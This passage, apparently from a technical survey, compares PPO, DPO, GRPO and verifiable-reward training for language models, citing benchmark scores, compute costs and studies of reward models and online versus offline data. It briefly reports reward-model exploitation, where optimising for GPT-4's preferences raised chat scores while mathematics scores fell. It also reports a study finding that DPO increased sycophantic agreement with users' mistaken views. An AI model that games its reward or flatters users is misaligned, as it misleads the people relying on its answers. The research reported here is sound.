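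The source of the training programs may explain some of DPO's failure. On CodeContests, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. On APPS, iterative DPO still used a dataset solution whenever all five of the model's attempts failed. If the training problems were about as hard for the 34B model as the test problems, that happened for roughly nine in ten interview-level problems. Much of the iterative training would then still have pushed the model towards code it would not have written itself. Bad labels can't explain the failure, because test cases identify correct programs nearly perfectly.

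PPO also trained for 16 epochs on the code tasks, while DPO trained for only one because it had already made the model worse by then. So these results are good evidence that PPO can use test cases well, but they don't compare the two methods at equal compute or show how PPO would do with a learned reward model for code.

### Three changes to PPO

A basic version of PPO would have lost badly on the same problems. Xu and colleagues began with batches of 64 and added three changes in turn:

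- **Advantage normalisation.** Subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation, so that the size of an update does not depend on the scale of the rewards.
- **Large batches.** Collect more responses before each round of updates. The default in the main experiments was 512.
- **A moving reference model.** Let the reference model slowly follow the policy, which loosens the KL penalty.

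| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

(The dialogue column is for Llama 2 7B and the APPS columns for Code Llama 34B.)

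The changes more than doubled the score on introductory problems and hardly affected dialogue. The group attributes most of the improvement to large batches, but normalisation accounts for 20 of the 26 points gained on those problems. Normalisation brought PPO back to about the level of the SFT model, and large batches then raised it clearly above that level. Because the group added the changes in a fixed order, the table doesn't show what large batches would have done alone.

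This partly supports the old suspicion that PPO's poor published results came from poor implementations. On APPS, testing only the basic version would have suggested that PPO ruins a model's programming ability. On dialogue, though, even the basic version performed much better than DPO.

### The same comparison on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison on five datasets, and PPO had the higher average on each one. The last four columns give PPO's score minus DPO's.

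| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Reasoning | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | +5.4 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
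| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO was statistically significant at the 5% level in a paired test. The most consistent gain was in coding, where much of PPO's advantage came from avoiding the drops in score that DPO sometimes caused. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, PPO's scores stayed between 45.6 and 47.7, and DPO's fell as low as 39.0.

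PPO's average safety advantage over DPO comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe but DPO reduced safety more. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind DPO on safety. Without the safety category, PPO would also have lost to DPO on Chatbot Arena.

PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of doing so. This may explain the improvement in reasoning. The loss in truthfulness, which appeared on every dataset except UltraFeedback, has no similar explanation.

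A lead of 0.7 points is also not much larger than the variation between runs. In an appendix, the group reports a score of 61.7 for the same UltraFeedback setup that scored 62.2 in the main comparison. PPO still led on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, where it averaged 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and DPO averaged 64.1.

### Why batches of 64 worked

Ivison and colleagues got these results with batches of 64, the size in Xu and colleagues' basic PPO. The two findings can be reconciled because Ivison's group normalised the advantages within each batch, the change that fixed PPO's poor performance on APPS. They also trained with a learned reward model on mostly chat data, and larger batches made no difference on Xu's dialogue test.

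The kind of reward is probably the main reason. A learned reward model gives every response its own score, so even a small batch contains many useful comparisons, whereas a test suite scores each program either 10 or 0. If 2% of a model's programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no passing program about 27% of the time, while a batch of 512 practically always contains at least one.

Ivison and colleagues tried generating responses to 512 prompts at once, while still updating on 64 at a time. This cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12, but its average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, practically the same as DPO's 61.0. The training was no longer fully online, because the policy changed between generating the responses and the later updates on them. Generating several responses per prompt and using larger updates recovered part of the drop in score.

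### What the methods cost

PPO is slow because the policy has to generate responses one token at a time during training. This took more than 95% of the time in Ivison and colleagues' runs. Unlike DPO, PPO also needs a value model and a reward model. For a 13B model on UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on 256 TPU chips, after about 10 hours of reward-model training. DPO took nine hours, about a ninth of PPO's total.

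Other groups have found similar ratios. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI reported that PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports about 33 hours on one GPU for DPO and about 80 hours on two to four GPUs for a newer online method, which is five to ten times as much GPU time.

These figures exclude the search for good settings. A developer with the budget for one PPO run could instead try DPO on several datasets, and in the 2024 comparisons the dataset mattered more than the algorithm.

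### Why Llama 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO

Meta had used reinforcement learning for Llama 2 Chat but chose DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a minimum word count. Meta published no PPO scores or settings, so outsiders can't judge how good its PPO was.

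Their DPO was also quite different from the offline version in the two academic studies. In each of six training rounds, annotators compared responses from recent models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest comparisons, so the data stayed close to what the policy was likely to write. The developers still trained a reward model, which they used to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for SFT.

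Meta also changed the DPO loss. The standard loss can fall even when both responses become less likely. If the chosen response becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the model is now less likely to produce the response that annotators preferred. Meta added a small SFT term on the chosen response to prevent this. It also left formatting tokens out of the loss, because they occur in both responses and the model had begun repeating itself or stopping abruptly. The drop in the chosen response's probability could also explain the meaningless programs on CodeContests, though Xu and colleagues did not test that.

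The Tülu 3 developers compared the methods directly in an early test on UltraFeedback. The SFT model averaged 55.7, the better of two PPO runs 55.5 and DPO 55.2. A DPO variant that divides each log-ratio by the response's length averaged 57.3 with one set of settings and 46.8 with another, so the settings made a far bigger difference than the choice between PPO and DPO.

In a later test with more suitable data, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO. The team tried several values of $\beta$ but trained the reward model only once and did not tune it. They acknowledged that PPO might improve with more work, but chose DPO for preference training because it required less compute. Several of them already knew PPO from working on the study by Ivison and colleagues.

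### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* kept PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer, and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the usual one, but the reward is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in Xu and colleagues' code experiments. The training set's roughly 30,000 prompts were either mathematics problems with known answers or instructions where a program could check whether the response complied.

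Applied to the finished DPO model, RLVR raised the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4, its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5, and its overall average rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70B model already scored 93.5 on GSM8K and did not improve on that benchmark.

Adding a learned reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and worse, but the reward model was still useful for initializing PPO's value model. When RLVR used a weak KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all the benchmarks usually dropped.

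### Where developers use DPO and online training now

In 2025 and 2026, many open recipes used both methods in separate stages. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of post-training.

For reinforcement learning, developers now often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight programs pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

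The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage for its 32B reasoning model:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

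DPO produced most of the gain in programming and all of the gain in chat. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved instruction following, where its training tasks resembled the benchmark, but the chat gain eventually disappeared. The team found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

Olmo 3's DPO data took little compute to make. A 32B model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6B model wrote the rejected ones. Further SFT on responses from the same 32B model made Olmo 3 worse, but with DPO it could learn from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. The reinforcement learning stage, based on GRPO, had no KL penalty, so the theory that PPO and DPO share an optimum does not apply to it.

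The gap in compute between DPO and reinforcement learning is wider than it was in 2024. A full set of DPO runs with different learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning stage took about five days. Extending it took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the 7B version of Olmo 3 for sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by GPT produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model, so the increase was at least partly due to the data.

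*Limite 1B* (2026) also puts DPO before reinforcement learning, and adds another round of SFT between later runs. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) puts an online form of DPO last, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation. The model generates new responses, and a reward model scores them after the reasoning text is removed.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses GRPO with a learned reward model, instead of DPO, for open-ended questions that no program can check. Its developers wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses rather than a fixed dataset. They considered HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets only as sources of prompts, and trained without the datasets' responses or human labels.

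## Reward models and training on freshly generated responses

Ivison and colleagues found that reward models that did better on the usual measures mostly did not produce better policies, even though PPO trains the policy against the reward model.

### Four reward models

The group trained two reward models at each of two sizes, 13B and 70B parameters. They trained one on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, including UltraFeedback and a set of mathematics solutions.

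They then evaluated the four reward models in three ways. The first was RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The second was best-of-16 selection, in which the SFT model generates 16 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. All four reward models chose from the same responses, so any difference in the results came from their choices. Finally, each reward model supplied the reward for a PPO run on the UltraFeedback prompts.

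| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

(The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks that need long answers. The SFT model scores about 51 on these without selection.)

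Training the 13B reward model on the mix raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model produced the best policy, but the policy's average was only 0.6 points higher than with the 13B version, and most of that gain came from GSM8K. Differences this small could be noise, given how much two runs of the same setup had varied. The runs with 70B reward models also used a weaker KL penalty, so the reward model was not the only difference. On Llama 3 8B, a 70B reward model raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8.

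Best-of-16 selection predicted policy performance somewhat better than RewardBench did, because the reward model it ranked first also produced the best policy. But it ranked the 13B UltraFeedback model last, and that model produced the second-best policy.

The GSM8K scores suggest that PPO made poor use of the reward models. Using the 70B mix reward model to select from 16 responses raised the SFT model's score from 46.0 to 67.5, but PPO with the same reward model reached only 51.5. The reward model could often identify a correct solution among the samples, yet PPO training made the policy only slightly more likely to produce one. On AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, PPO scored 31.6 and selection only 19.0. A likely reason is that a style GPT-4 prefers can be applied to almost any prompt, while each mathematics problem needs its own solution.

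### Weaker penalties and longer training

The best KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ depended on the reward model. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the overall average fell sharply as $\beta$ decreased. The 70B reward model was more robust and did best at a lower $\beta$, which fits earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest $\beta$ tested, even as GSM8K scores fell. Ivison and colleagues point out that GPT-4 labelled the reward models' training data and also judges AlpacaEval 2 responses. Optimising harder for GPT-4's preferences therefore raises AlpacaEval 2 scores even when it makes the model worse at mathematics.

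Longer training had a similar effect. The group extended their best run, which used the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, from one pass through the prompts to three. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of it. In other experiments, training for more than one pass sometimes made the policy collapse.

### New prompts without new labels

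Unlike DPO, PPO can train on prompts that have no labelled pairs. Ivison and colleagues tested whether this helps by running PPO on the questions from GSM8K's training set. With a 70B reward model, the policy scored 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model and at most 58% for PPO with the full set of UltraFeedback prompts.

The weaker reward models benefited less. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because the reward model had seen few mathematics questions and scored the answers inaccurately.

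A broader mix of prompts did not help either. The group combined UltraFeedback with 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts, then cut the mixture to UltraFeedback's original size. The overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. On Llama 3 8B it fell from 65.8 to 58.9, with reasoning down by 20 points. The group does not explain this drop. Targeted prompts seem useful for a developer who cares about one skill and has a reward model that can judge it.

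### Does the order of the responses matter?

It is not obvious why online training should help. In the comparisons on matched data, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so generating and scoring new responses adds no new judgements from annotators. One answer is Song and colleagues' coverage result, that DPO needs data covering more of the possible responses than online training does.

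*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested several other explanations for the gap. Its online and offline runs both used IPO rather than PPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of increasing it indefinitely. The runs differed only in where the responses came from.

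An 11B "golden" preference model replaced human annotators, both to label the original pairs and to judge the final policies. The online runs used a 770M preference model trained on the labelled pairs, with no access to the golden model during training. The offline runs trained a 770M policy directly on those pairs. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, although the offline runs were tuned more thoroughly.

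The group also saved every pair that an online run had generated. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Although the responses and labels were the same, on most datasets this policy did little better than one from ordinary offline training. On Chatbot Arena data it came much closer to the online result.

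So wider coverage alone cannot explain the gap. In the shuffled data, a policy near the start of training may get a pair generated by a much later policy, containing responses the earlier policy would almost never produce. Performance fell only when the shuffling became heavy, so the responses didn't have to be perfectly fresh, which is encouraging for semi-online methods such as iterative DPO.

Offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model when both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, even though those responses were high quality. Results were better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where offline training starts.

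Tang and colleagues also used the policies as classifiers, checking whether each policy's log-ratios ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. Offline policies got 60–70% of the training pairs right, while online policies did no better than chance. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among the offline policies, classification accuracy correlated little with win rate. Offline training also lowered the probability of the chosen responses more than online training did. Meta's extra SFT term was meant to prevent this drop.

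The loss function affects how much the order matters. The group repeated the shuffling test with a simpler loss, which trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair and ignores the other. With this loss, training on shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Order may therefore matter partly because losses such as IPO and DPO compare two responses.

### When fresh responses help most

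In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when training on fresh responses matters. They created tasks in which the true reward depended only on response length, and varied how many responses PPO generated before updating on them. When PPO generated more at once, the later updates used older responses.

When shorter responses were always better, the SFT model rarely wrote the best ones, and PPO did better with fresher data. Fresher data made almost no difference when the reward favoured responses of average length, which the SFT model already wrote often. Fresher data helped most when shorter was better and the preference data consisted mostly of truncated responses, which were unlike the SFT model's own.

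This could help explain why the gap is large in competitive programming and small in chat. An SFT model often produces acceptable chat responses but rarely produces correct solutions to hard programming problems. Training for programming therefore has to change the policy more, and a policy that changes a lot needs feedback on the responses it generates during training.

On the length tasks where fresh responses helped, DPO trained on fresh responses labelled by a reward model learned faster than PPO and found a better solution, so PPO itself was not essential. Tajwar and colleagues caution that this result may not hold in other settings.

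### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made the puzzle sharper by proving an equivalence that does not depend on the amount of data or its coverage. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. The best-fitting reward is then the implied reward of the best DPO policy, up to a constant for each prompt, so the detour through a reward model ends where DPO would have gone directly. (The theorem sets $\beta = 1$ and also requires the best DPO policy to be one that the network can represent.)

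Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found that online DPO outperformed offline DPO when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and was trained on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whether the group used all of the preference data or only a fraction of it.

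The number of updates was the same, so extra training does not explain the difference. Almost tripling the online training set by adding prompts barely improved the result.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A reward model likewise scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each word to fit the rest of the response. DPO's implied reward is calculated from the policy's probability for each word, so learning that reward is as hard as learning to write.

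This is consistent with the theorem. The two networks may be able to represent the same functions, but training on limited data tends to find simple ones first. If a simple reward function explains the preferences, the reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

To test the idea, the group looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by this measure, and if it knows the summary, it could write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so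 there was still room to improve.

These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. A two-word summary leaves little room for the policy to drift from the training data. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help.

Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the responses matters too. When the SFT model generated the original response pairs and GPT-4o labeled them, a round of online DPO starting from the SFT model was no better than offline DPO. Much of the first round's usual advantage may therefore come from replacing other models' responses with the policy's own. A further round, starting from the offline DPO policy, still improved the results.

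### Explicit and implicit reward models

If judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, a separate reward model should judge better than the one implied by a DPO policy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using Gemma and Mistral models with 2B to 7B parameters. On test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, each was more accurate about half the time. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate over 90% of the time. The DPO policy's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

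Swamy and colleagues found that the separate reward model had an advantage even on pairs like those in its training data, so the two studies differ on how general the advantage is. In both, it appears on unfamiliar responses, which a reward model has to score as the policy changes.

The difference also affected the final policy. Lin and colleagues started with a 2B Gemma model whose AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after offline DPO. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised the win rate to 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the new responses, but to only 11.1% when the labels came from the DPO policy's own implied reward.

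However, a separate reward model does not always help. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that, with unlimited data, whether it helps depends on which network is too limited to represent its target. If only the policy is too limited, reinforcement learning on the learned reward does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning. If both are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

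The paper constructs a case with limited data that favours the separate reward model even when both networks are adequate. The true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and there are $n$ preference pairs. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model restricted to a few features can achieve an error of order $k \log d / n$. With 10,000 features, of which ten matter, the numerators are 10,000 for DPO and about 92 for the reward model, ignoring constants. Ordinary reward models are not restricted this way, so the practical benefit depends on how strongly their training favours simple rewards.

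*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) introduces DP3O, a method that aims to provide the benefit of a separate preference model without generating new responses. DP3O trains a preference model on the original pairs and uses its predicted probabilities as additional labels for offline training. For example, a predicted probability of 73% that Canberra is preferred to Sydney gives the loss a finite minimum, unlike a single annotator's choice. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

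This suggests that much of the benefit of iterative DPO comes from the preference model's judgements. But Tang and colleagues' shuffled data also had labels from a separate preference model, and offline training on it usually still did worse than online training. Better labels and fresh responses probably both help, by amounts that depend on the loss, the task and the model. With larger policies, of up to 11B parameters, the performance gap between training on shuffled and online data narrowed on two of the three tasks Tang and colleagues tested, so the order of the responses may matter less for larger models.
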